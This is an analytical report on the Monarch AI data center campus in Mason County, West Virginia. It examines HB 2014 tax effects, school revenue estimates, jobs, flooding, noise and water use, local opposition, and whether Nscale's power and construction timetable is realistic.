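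The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *HB 2014 fact sheet* (2025) objects to where the redirected money goes. The center argues that property tax should pay for local services and that the richest 20% of households would get two-thirds of the benefit of an income tax cut. It also warns that the state might have to cut schools, Medicaid and infrastructure if it came to rely on a few data centers and lost one. That concern is reasonable, because a permanent tax cut would outlast any one generation of AI chips. The division of property tax expires at the end of 2055.

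### Could the schools really get $90 million a year?

State Treasurer Larry Pack published the estimate in mid-October, about three weeks before Mason County voted on renewing its school excess levy (Jenkins (2026), in *Mason County Schools excess levy election now has annual $90 million consequence*). The schools' share of data center tax comes from excess and bond levies, so they would have lost nearly all of the $90 million if voters had rejected the renewal. Meadows reported that voters approved it in November.

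Muchow had explained the Treasury's method in August, using projects in Berkeley and Putnam counties. The Treasury takes 60% of a property's market value and multiplies it by the tax rate. Land and buildings count at full cost, while high-tech equipment such as servers counts at only 5% of its original cost. If Mason's school levy has the same rate as Putnam's, 91.8 cents per $100 of assessed value, then

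school revenue = market value × 0.60 × 0.00918.

For $90 million a year, the two campuses would need a combined taxable value of about $16.3 billion.

The estimates below use Muchow's method to check whether that is plausible. Where they include Tamarack, a $12 billion project, they assume that 40% of its cost is for buildings and 60% for servers, as in the Berkeley County project. Monarch's first phase would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to its planning documents, though Nscale advertises only "more than $20 billion" of investment.

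| Assumption about Monarch | Taxable value of both campuses | School revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $20 billion, divided like the Berkeley project | $13.8 billion | $76 million |
| Planning documents, with half of the non-chip spending valued at 5% | $20.1 billion | $111 million |
| Planning documents, with all non-chip spending at full value | $31.5 billion | $174 million |
| Anthropic's building only, at full value, without Tamarack | $8.8 billion | $48 million |

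The treasurer's figure is near the low end of the range for two finished campuses, so it seems realistic, perhaps even cautious. But the projects do not exist yet. Tamarack also needs more than 2 GW from a grid with long waits for new connections, so the schools probably won't receive the full amount for several years.

If assessors count Monarch's $47 billion of chips at 5% of cost, the schools get $13 million a year from them. At full cost, they would get about $259 million. This is a generous tax break, but Ohio and Pennsylvania don't tax such equipment at all, according to Muchow. Virginia taxes it heavily at first and reduces the taxable share to 5% by the sixth year.

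How the state will value the engines, transformers and cooling equipment is less clear. If it values the $3.2 billion power plant at full cost, the plant would bring the schools about $18 million a year, but at 5% of cost it would bring less than $1 million. Mason County will have little control over the valuation because the companies file their property returns with a state board, not the county assessor. Muchow expects the state to base its valuations partly on the data centers' income, which could produce a very different total. The taxable value of buildings and machines also normally falls as they age, which the Treasury's method does not account for.

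Nscale (2026) expects to pay $87 million in new taxes to Mason County's schools, based on a study it commissioned from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. If the $87 million is a yearly figure, Monarch alone would provide almost as much as the treasurer expects from both campuses. If it covers several years, Nscale's forecast is far lower than the treasurer's.

Matt Irby, the state tax commissioner, warned lawmakers in May that it would be years before the state had a large data center it could formally assess, according to Schulz.

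Still, even half of $90 million would transform the school system. Mason County probably has fewer than 4,000 pupils, so the full amount would be more than $22,000 per pupil each year. Voters might reasonably ask for a lower excess levy, which would reduce the tax on their homes but also the schools' income from the data centers. They will get regular chances because West Virginia's excess levies last at most five years.

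### How many jobs will there be?

Nscale plans for 700 permanent jobs, according to *AI data center aims for 2027 launch, 700 permanent jobs* (Hamilton, 2026). Some older figures that still circulate are for Fidelis's hydrogen project.

| Source | Project | Permanent jobs | Construction jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, on the 2023 state agreement | Hydrogen plant | 125 | More than 5,500 |
| West Virginia Governor's Office, 2023 | Four-phase hydrogen plan | 800 | 4,200 |
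| Hamilton, April 2026 | Monarch | 700 | No figure |
| Nscale, campus page | Monarch's first phase | Hundreds | Thousands |

Seven hundred jobs would matter in Mason County, which has about 25,000 people. They would equal about 7% of its labor force of roughly 10,000. The number also looks believable, because a site with 864 engines needs far more mechanics than a data center that buys its power.

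The campus would still create very few jobs for its cost. At $71 billion for 700 permanent positions, each job would cost about $100 million. The much larger number of construction jobs will last only as long as Nscale keeps building, though an expansion to 8 GW could take many years. Construction unions across the country tend to support data centers mainly because large sites provide steady work.

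Some of the workers will live outside Mason County. Point Pleasant is across the river from Ohio, and neither certification section requires a company to hire locally. Under an agreement between the two states, Ohio residents who work in West Virginia pay income tax on their wages to Ohio.

### The July flooding case

In July 2026, WVDEP found that water had overwhelmed the site's stormwater and erosion controls. This contributed to flooding and left sediment in a neighboring residential area, according to Schulz (2026), in *Data Center Development Faces State Intervention For Failing To Prevent Flooding*. Coyne reported in September that construction had flooded several neighbors' homes.

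Clearing land causes this problem because bare, compacted ground quickly sheds much of the rain that plants and loose soil would normally soak up. The water also carries away soil that roots no longer hold in place. Builders usually direct the runoff into ponds, where the soil can settle before the water leaves the site.

A common standard for these ponds is 3,600 cubic feet of storage for every acre that drains into them, or about one inch of water over that acre. An inch of runoff from 500 cleared acres is about 13.6 million gallons. A second heavy storm can easily overwhelm the ponds if they are still full from the first, or if sediment has taken up some of their space.

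WVDEP's order to correct the violations did not end the project. Coyne mentions the flooded homes but no fine or compensation. Homeowners could still sue for damage, since HB 2014 removes local ordinances but not their property rights.

The case supports part of each side's argument. State officials are right that certified data centers remain subject to environmental law, because WVDEP investigated and acted. But it acted after the water had reached people's homes, and the county could not have used its own development rules to require larger ponds in advance.

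### Noise, dust and water

Noise could become the most noticeable effect once the engines start. A large generator set in a good soundproof enclosure typically measures about 75 decibels at 7 meters. The estimated first-phase load would need 690 engines running at full output. Noise from separate machines adds up logarithmically, so 690 engines are

10 × log₁₀(690) ≈ 28 decibels

louder than one. Moving from 7 meters to one kilometer away reduces the level by about 43 decibels. That leaves roughly 60 decibels, comparable to a normal conversation. Hills, trees, air and the buildings themselves might reduce it by another 5 to 10 decibels.

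Even 50 decibels would be well above the 40-decibel limit that the World Health Organization has recommended outside homes at night. The noise would also be continuous, and cooling fans would add to it. Better exhaust silencers, heavier enclosures and sound walls could reduce it considerably, but they are much cheaper to include in the design than to add later. HB 2014 prevents the county from setting a noise limit, and the code sections on microgrids and data centers contain no state limit.

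Dust is mostly a problem during construction. Bare soil can wash off the site in a storm or blow onto nearby homes in dry weather, and trucks on dirt roads stir up more dust. Builders usually spray the roads with water, cover their loads and replant finished areas quickly. Replanting also reduces flooding.

Water use depends mainly on how Nscale cools the computers. The Sierra Club warns that large data centers can use up to 5 million gallons a day. If Monarch removed all the heat from 1.38 GW of computers by evaporating water, it would use about 13 million gallons a day. That would be a serious demand on wells or a small town's water system, but less than 0.1% of the Ohio River's average flow past the county.

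But the campus could use far less than that. In a closed-loop system with dry coolers, water carries heat from the chips to outdoor radiators and then returns, so very little evaporates. NVIDIA designed its Vera Rubin racks to accept cooling water as warm as 45°C, which makes dry cooling practical even on hot days. The fans use more electricity than evaporative cooling would, so saving water this way would slightly increase the plant's fuel use and emissions.

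The certification rules require new applicants to offer a plan for reducing effects like these. A useful plan for Monarch would give maximum noise levels at the nearest homes, a daily water limit and a minimum pond size, so residents could tell whether Nscale was keeping its promises. Nscale's most specific local commitment so far is a $500,000 gift for science and trades education in the county's schools, which does not address these effects.

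### Who supports the project, and who opposes it?

Morrisey argues that West Virginia has learned from other states' mistakes and will share the benefits of data centers with its residents, according to E&E News' *West Virginia seeks to blunt data center opposition with new plan*. He stresses that half of the redirected tax will go toward reducing and possibly ending the state income tax. He also says that Starwood, not other electricity customers, will pay for Tamarack's grid equipment.

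Mason County's representatives also support Monarch. State Senator Amy Grady welcomed it in March as an investment in local jobs and families. Delegate Jonathan Pinson promised to keep listening to residents and to bring the parties together.

According to Meadows, state energy director Nick Preservati defends the project on health grounds, saying that West Virginia also struggles with obesity, heart disease, diabetes and drug overdoses, and that better jobs can improve people's health. That is true in general, but the people who get the jobs may not be the ones who live closest to the engines, and the added income won't make the air there cleaner.

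Chris Morris, who directs the state's Data Economy Office, told lawmakers that many common objections to data centers are myths, according to Mountain Media News. His list included claims that they drain the state's water, escape environmental regulation, raise electric bills and benefit only the state government. He is right that data centers are subject to environmental regulation and that, in Mason County, the revenue does not go only to the state. Whether he is right about water depends on the cooling system each project chooses.

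Opponents object to both the project's effects and how the state approved it. In March, West Virginia Citizen Action and two other groups held a meeting in Point Pleasant. Morgan King of Citizen Action complained of "an absurd lack of transparency" and argued that residents already live with pollution from power plants in both West Virginia and Ohio. Residents have since formed their own group, Mason United, which is concerned about the campus's environmental effects and the flooding.

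The Sierra Club asks what will happen to the buildings and power plants if smaller, more efficient computers make them unnecessary. If Monarch closed, the taxable value of its property would collapse, possibly after the county's schools had used the tax revenue to hire staff and build classrooms. The schools could reduce this risk by using early revenue for repairs and savings rather than permanent commitments.

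Some opponents live outside Mason County and will get none of its tax revenue. Jordan Charbonneau and Scott Lanham spent three years building an off-grid home in Putnam County, and the gas pipeline to Monarch would cross their land. *West Virginia groups and local governments demand data center oversight* (Johnson, 2026) includes their account and reports that the state had approved the pipeline. Putnam County would receive only its small share of the money that HB 2014 distributes statewide.

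### Can local governments regain control?

Local governments have tried resolutions and proposed ordinances, but by late October none had restored their authority over certified projects. Putnam County's commission passed a resolution in September after Google announced a data center there. The commission expects developers to pay all their utility costs, protect the water supply and limit light and noise.

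The resolution has political value because developers can see what the county wants before they finish their designs. But HB 2014 specifically bars counties from using a resolution to limit a certified project, so Putnam could not enforce those terms if Google objected. Charbonneau called the resolution "a good sign" but doubted it would mean anything under the state law.

Only the legislature can give the counties their powers back, and its leaders have supported the law. House Speaker Roger Hanshaw praised Monarch in March. The Sierra Club notes that he also works as a lawyer for Fundamental Data, which is developing the Tucker County data center.

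Mason County could ask Nscale to accept limits on noise, water and truck traffic in a voluntary contract. Nscale has some reason to agree, since it wants to expand from 2 GW to 8 GW and will need local workers and goodwill for years. But the county has a weak bargaining position because it has no permit to withhold or tax break to offer.

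## Is the timetable holding?

AIP and Caterpillar's January forecast of first power in 2026 has almost certainly failed. In early December the plant still had no final air permit, and there was no public report of any generator set reaching Mason County. Nscale's later dates are still possible. Its date for the first computing, late 2027, leaves almost no room for delay. To reach the full 2 GW in the first half of 2028, Nscale would have to add power more than twice as fast as xAI has near Memphis.

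### How the dates moved

When Nscale took over the project, it moved the target for 2 GW to the first half of 2028 (Nscale, 2026), seven weeks after AIP had forecast 2027. The later target doesn't imply that Caterpillar was running late. EnergyTech's *NScale Acquires 8-GW Monarch Compute Campus Project in West Virginia* gives it alongside the original delivery dates, with the last engines still due in August 2027. Nscale allowed up to ten months to install and test them, while AIP had allowed about four.

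Nscale's power chief, Daniel Shapiro, then gave a much earlier date. He expected construction to finish by the end of 2026 and about 2 GW of power to be available early in 2027 (Ross, 2026, *Construction ‘weeks away,’ Mason County data center operational in early 2027*). That was impossible under the Caterpillar order. By the end of March 2027, seven months into the delivery period, only about 467 of the engines were due, enough for 1.2 GW if all of them ran. Shapiro may have meant that the first power would come early in 2027 and the full 2 GW later.

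By late August, when news of the Anthropic contract came out, the expected start was again the end of 2027 (Sævold, 2026, *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*).

| Date | Promise or event | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 28, 2026 | AIP and Caterpillar forecast first power in 2026 and 2 GW in 2027 | First date almost certainly missed, second replaced |
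| March 2026 | The state permits an 80.8-acre pad for part of the power plant | No report of engine foundations |
| March 17 | Nscale forecasts first computing in late 2027 and 2 GW by mid-2028 | Still the latest dates for both |
| April | Crews start clearing the site, and Nscale's subsidiary applies for the air permit | No final permit |
| After the March sale | Shapiro forecasts 2 GW early in 2027 | Out of reach |
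| May 5 | A state inspector records "large dust clouds" | Ground work continued into the fall |
| July | The state orders Nscale's subsidiary to fix its stormwater controls | No report of a long stoppage |
| August 25 | Anthropic signs for 460 MW | No committed financing in mid-November |
| September | Engine deliveries due to begin | No report of a delivery |
| September 20 | The site manager says building construction will start soon | No report that it has started |
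| End of 2026 | Gas pipeline due | No report of completion |
| August 2027 | Last engines due | Future |
| 2031 | Full 8 GW due | Future, with no engines announced beyond the first phase |

The details of the pad permit and the May inspection come from the newsletter measuredai, in *Microsoft's Monarch Option*.

### Has any engine arrived?

Coverage of the site up to December 1 doesn't mention Caterpillar delivering any generator sets, or Nscale installing or running any. If deliveries had followed the companies' January plan, about 200 engines would have arrived by the end of November.

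The evidence suggests that the site wasn't ready for them. Cleanview checked satellite images in the summer and saw cleared land, with no data center buildings or generating equipment under construction. In September, the site manager, Jason Bechtle, told Jenkins that crews were "continuing with civil work", which means earthmoving, drainage and roads. Bechtle also said that everything was going well. On December 1, Meadows still described the power plant as proposed.

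The main engines are almost certainly not running yet, because Nscale has no permit to operate them and the pipeline that will supply them wasn't due until the end of the year. Some could be in storage, however. Equipment contracts often count a machine as delivered when it leaves the factory or reaches the dealer's yard, so Nscale could already own engines that haven't reached Mason County.

Taking delivery of engines before they can be installed would add financing and storage costs. If each 2.5 MW set costs $1.5 million, a plausible price, the deliveries scheduled by the end of March 2027 would be worth about $700 million, and financing them at 10% would cost about $6 million a month. Nscale would also have to keep the engines dry and turn them over occasionally to prevent corrosion.

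Postponing would be cheaper if Caterpillar agreed to hold Nscale's place in the production schedule. Otherwise, paying for storage would probably be better than joining the back of a very long queue.

### Can Caterpillar make the engines in time?

An order of 800 engines over 12 months means about 67 a month, or three every working day. To supply all 864 in that time, Caterpillar would need to deliver 72 a month.

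The air permit application specifies the G3520K, measuredai reports, so Monarch will very likely get that engine. Other data center developers want this continuous-duty model too. Joule's 4 GW project in Utah uses it and would need about 1,600 engines if they supplied all of its power, twice as many as AIP ordered. Caterpillar also agreed in 2025 to work with Hunt Energy on up to 1 GW of power for data centers, starting in Texas.

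When Caterpillar (2026) published its third-quarter results on October 29, its backlog, the value of the orders it had accepted but not yet filled, had reached $78 billion, almost double the figure a year earlier (Owens, 2026, *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand*). That equals about 14 months of the company's total sales at their 2024 rate. The backlog covers everything Caterpillar makes, including mining trucks and excavators, so it doesn't show how long a customer waits for a generator set. At $1.5 million per engine, AIP's order would be about 1.5% of the backlog.

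Caterpillar's backlog is a smaller threat to Monarch than its size suggests, because AIP ordered fairly early. The backlog was about $51 billion at the end of 2025, so at least a third of the present total came in after AIP's order. Those later orders should come after Monarch's in the queue, unless Caterpillar gives other customers priority.

They would matter more for any engines that Nscale still has to buy, including the 64 in the permit application that AIP's order doesn't seem to cover. Nscale could manage without those 64 for a while, because the application puts the campus's peak demand at about 1.8 GW and 800 engines can produce 2 GW. That would leave only a 10% margin for breakdowns and maintenance. The later 6 GW would take another 2,400 engines.

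Caterpillar is expanding its factories to meet this demand. In late 2025 it announced a $725 million investment in its large-engine plant in Lafayette, Indiana, and planned to double its large-engine capacity by 2030. Industrial Info Resources' *Caterpillar Rides U.S. Demand for Data Centers, Mines* reports nearly $2 billion of active and proposed Caterpillar projects. New production lines take years to build and staff, so they will probably help Monarch's later phases more than its first.

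Caterpillar has not said publicly whether it can keep to the Monarch schedule, and it declined to comment when The Information wrote about the project in March. Stu Pann, a senior adviser to Nscale, told the publication that the generators were "small and fast to deploy". But each month that Nscale can't install them reduces that advantage.

The engines also need switchgear, and recently buyers have often waited a year or more for it. The president of Powell Industries, which makes switchgear structures, visited the Point Pleasant area with Shapiro and the chief executive of Caterpillar, so Powell may well be the supplier, though Ross doesn't report an order.

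### Which steps remain?

Nscale can build data halls while the state reviews the engines, and Hope Gas can lay its pipeline while Caterpillar builds generator sets. Other remaining steps have to happen in order. Nscale probably can't pour engine foundations before it has the air permit, and it can't bolt down engines without foundations or run them without gas. The chips need tested power, working cooling and a finished building.

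The table gives a possible schedule for these steps for the first 72-engine power node. It assumes that public comment on the air permit opens in mid-December and that the state then takes 14 weeks, as it did for Mountain State Clean Energy's gas plant. The other durations are rough assumptions for a fast project. Nscale has not published a schedule this detailed.

| Step | What it needs first | Assumed time | Finished by |
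|---|---|---|---|
| Final air permit | Draft permit and public comment | 14 weeks | Late March 2027 |
| Foundations, pipes and cable routes | Air permit | 3 months | Late June 2027 |
| Engine installation | Foundations, engines, switchgear | 3 months | Late September 2027 |
| Testing | Gas, batteries, exhaust treatment | 2 months | Late November 2027 |
| First computing | Tested power, building, cooling, chips | 1 month | Late December 2027 |

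Under these assumptions, Nscale would only just meet its late-2027 date. It could save a month or two by installing the first engines while crews were still pouring the last foundations. But if public comment opened in March instead of December, the same schedule would end in March 2028.

#### Testing the engines

After an engine is bolted to the floor, mechanics still have to align the generator and connect the fuel, cooling, exhaust and cables. They then run each engine alone, usually on a load bank (a set of large resistors that turns the electricity into heat), so that testing can start before the computers arrive. After that, they connect the engines to one another and to the batteries and test the whole node with sudden load changes and deliberate failures.

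If a crew needed two days to test one engine, six crews could test a node in 24 days. At that rate, testing all 12 nodes would take over nine months, so Nscale would need more crews to reach 2 GW by mid-2028.

The exhaust treatment adds work because each engine has its own SCR unit and oxidation catalyst. According to the application, SCR removes 98% of the nitrogen oxides, leaving the whole plant with potential emissions of about 506 short tons a year. An earlier estimate, based on typical figures for engines and catalysts, was 1,470. But 98% is hard to achieve on 864 engines, because each one has to receive almost exactly the right dose of urea. If SCR removed 96% instead, the engines would emit twice as much nitrogen oxide.

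#### What is holding up the date?

The air permit now seems to be the main limit on first power. Measured AI's newsletter called engine deliveries the "long-pole item", the part of the schedule that takes longest, which was reasonable in the summer, before any engines were due. By December the permit had become the bigger problem, because there would have been nowhere to install the engines even if they had arrived on time.

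The engines for the first node could arrive more than eight months late without delaying the first power. Under the January schedule, Caterpillar would have delivered them by early October 2026, but under the schedule above they aren't needed until late June 2027. The pipeline has about nine months of slack, since Hope Gas plans to finish it by the end of 2026 and the first tests would start in late September 2027.

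The data center building has much less. Each of the three buildings has about 1.7 million square feet. At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe broke ground in June 2024 on two data center buildings totaling about a million square feet, and chips were running there by September 2025. If Nscale started building in October 2026 and also took 15 months, the first chips would start in January 2028. The H-shaped design should help, because Nscale can open one wing while crews finish the others. Each wing needs at most about 150 MW, which one power node can supply.

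Financing could soon matter more to the timetable than the permit or the building. According to its stock market prospectus, Nscale needs additional financing for 2027 (Dobler (2026), in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung*). It would have to pay for most of the first building's engines, cooling equipment and chips that year. A lender may want to see the final air permit before committing billions of dollars, so a late permit could delay the financing as well as the engines.

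### How quickly have others built?

xAI is the best comparison among AI companies because it has built more onsite power than anyone else. It began bringing gas turbines to its first Memphis site in the summer of 2024. By April 2025 it had 35 of them there, with a combined capacity of about 421 MW. By Thomas's count, xAI had about 1.5 GW of onsite power at all its sites near Memphis by mid-2026.

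xAI had advantages that Monarch lacks. It moved its first computers into an existing factory, and it used mobile turbines that arrive on trailers and need little permanent construction. It also installed turbines before it had air permits, on the argument that they were temporary. The county didn't approve a permit for the first site until July 2025, and then for only 15 turbines. Nscale can't copy this approach with 864 permanent engines.

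IPP3, the grid-connected plant in Jordan, is closer to Monarch in that its piston engines are permanent. Its builders took about two years from contract to full operation.

The last column of the table divides capacity by time.

| Project | Capacity | Time | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's first Memphis site | 421 MW | About 10 months from the first turbines | 42 MW a month |
| All xAI sites near Memphis | About 1,500 MW | About 2 years from the first turbines | 62 MW a month |
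| IPP3, Jordan | 573 MW | About 2 years from contract | 24 MW a month |
| Monarch, from the January order to mid-2028 | 2,160 MW | 29 months | 74 MW a month |
| Monarch, from a permit in late March 2027 to mid-2028 | 2,160 MW | 15 months | 144 MW a month |

Nscale's plan allowed 29 months from AIP's order, which was ambitious but believable because it required adding power only slightly faster than xAI has. But at least the first 14 months will probably pass before any main engine can be installed. Nscale would then need to add power 2.3 times as fast as xAI has, and six times as fast as the builders of IPP3.

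The project could beat xAI's pace. All the main engines are the same model, every node has the same layout, and crews should get faster with practice. If enough workers are available, they can build several nodes at once. xAI's average pace also depended on how much power it wanted as well as how fast it could build.

Still, 2 GW by mid-2028 seems unlikely. If Nscale got a permit in late March 2027 and then matched xAI's pace, it would finish the four nodes for Anthropic's building around March 2028 and all 12 in early 2030. Even at twice that pace, it would not finish all 12 until late summer 2028.

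Missing the 2 GW target may not matter much at first, because Anthropic's building needs only a third of the engines. Unless another customer signs soon, Nscale has good reason to finish the four nodes for that building first and slow down the rest. The campus could then miss its advertised date by a year or more without being late for its only known customer.

### Nscale's record, and what happens if Monarch is late

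Nscale's record on other dates and forecasts is mixed at best. The data center it is building in Glomfjord, Norway, for TikTok's owner ByteDance was six months behind schedule in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). A similar delay at Monarch would push the first computing to about mid-2028.

Nscale's financial forecasts have been too optimistic as well. Documents that Goldman Sachs prepared for its fundraising put Nscale's revenue at $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027 if the purchase of AIP went through, The Information reported. Nscale's estimated revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $308 million. It would have to earn almost four times that in the last three months to reach $1.5 billion.

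Nscale also has a great deal to build. At the end of August, about 25,000 of the 461,000 chips in its contracts were active, or a little over 5%. The company has to divide its managers, engineers and money between Monarch and its other projects.

The Anthropic contract gives Nscale a strong reason to deliver on time. Nscale's customer contracts set delivery milestones and penalties for missing them, and Anthropic can end part of its agreement if Nscale misses a stated deadline. EconoTimes doesn't report the deadline or how much of the contract Anthropic could cancel. A deadline a few months after the planned start would leave Nscale time for a late permit. If the deadline is the end of 2027, a delay of a few weeks could put part of the $44.6 billion at risk.
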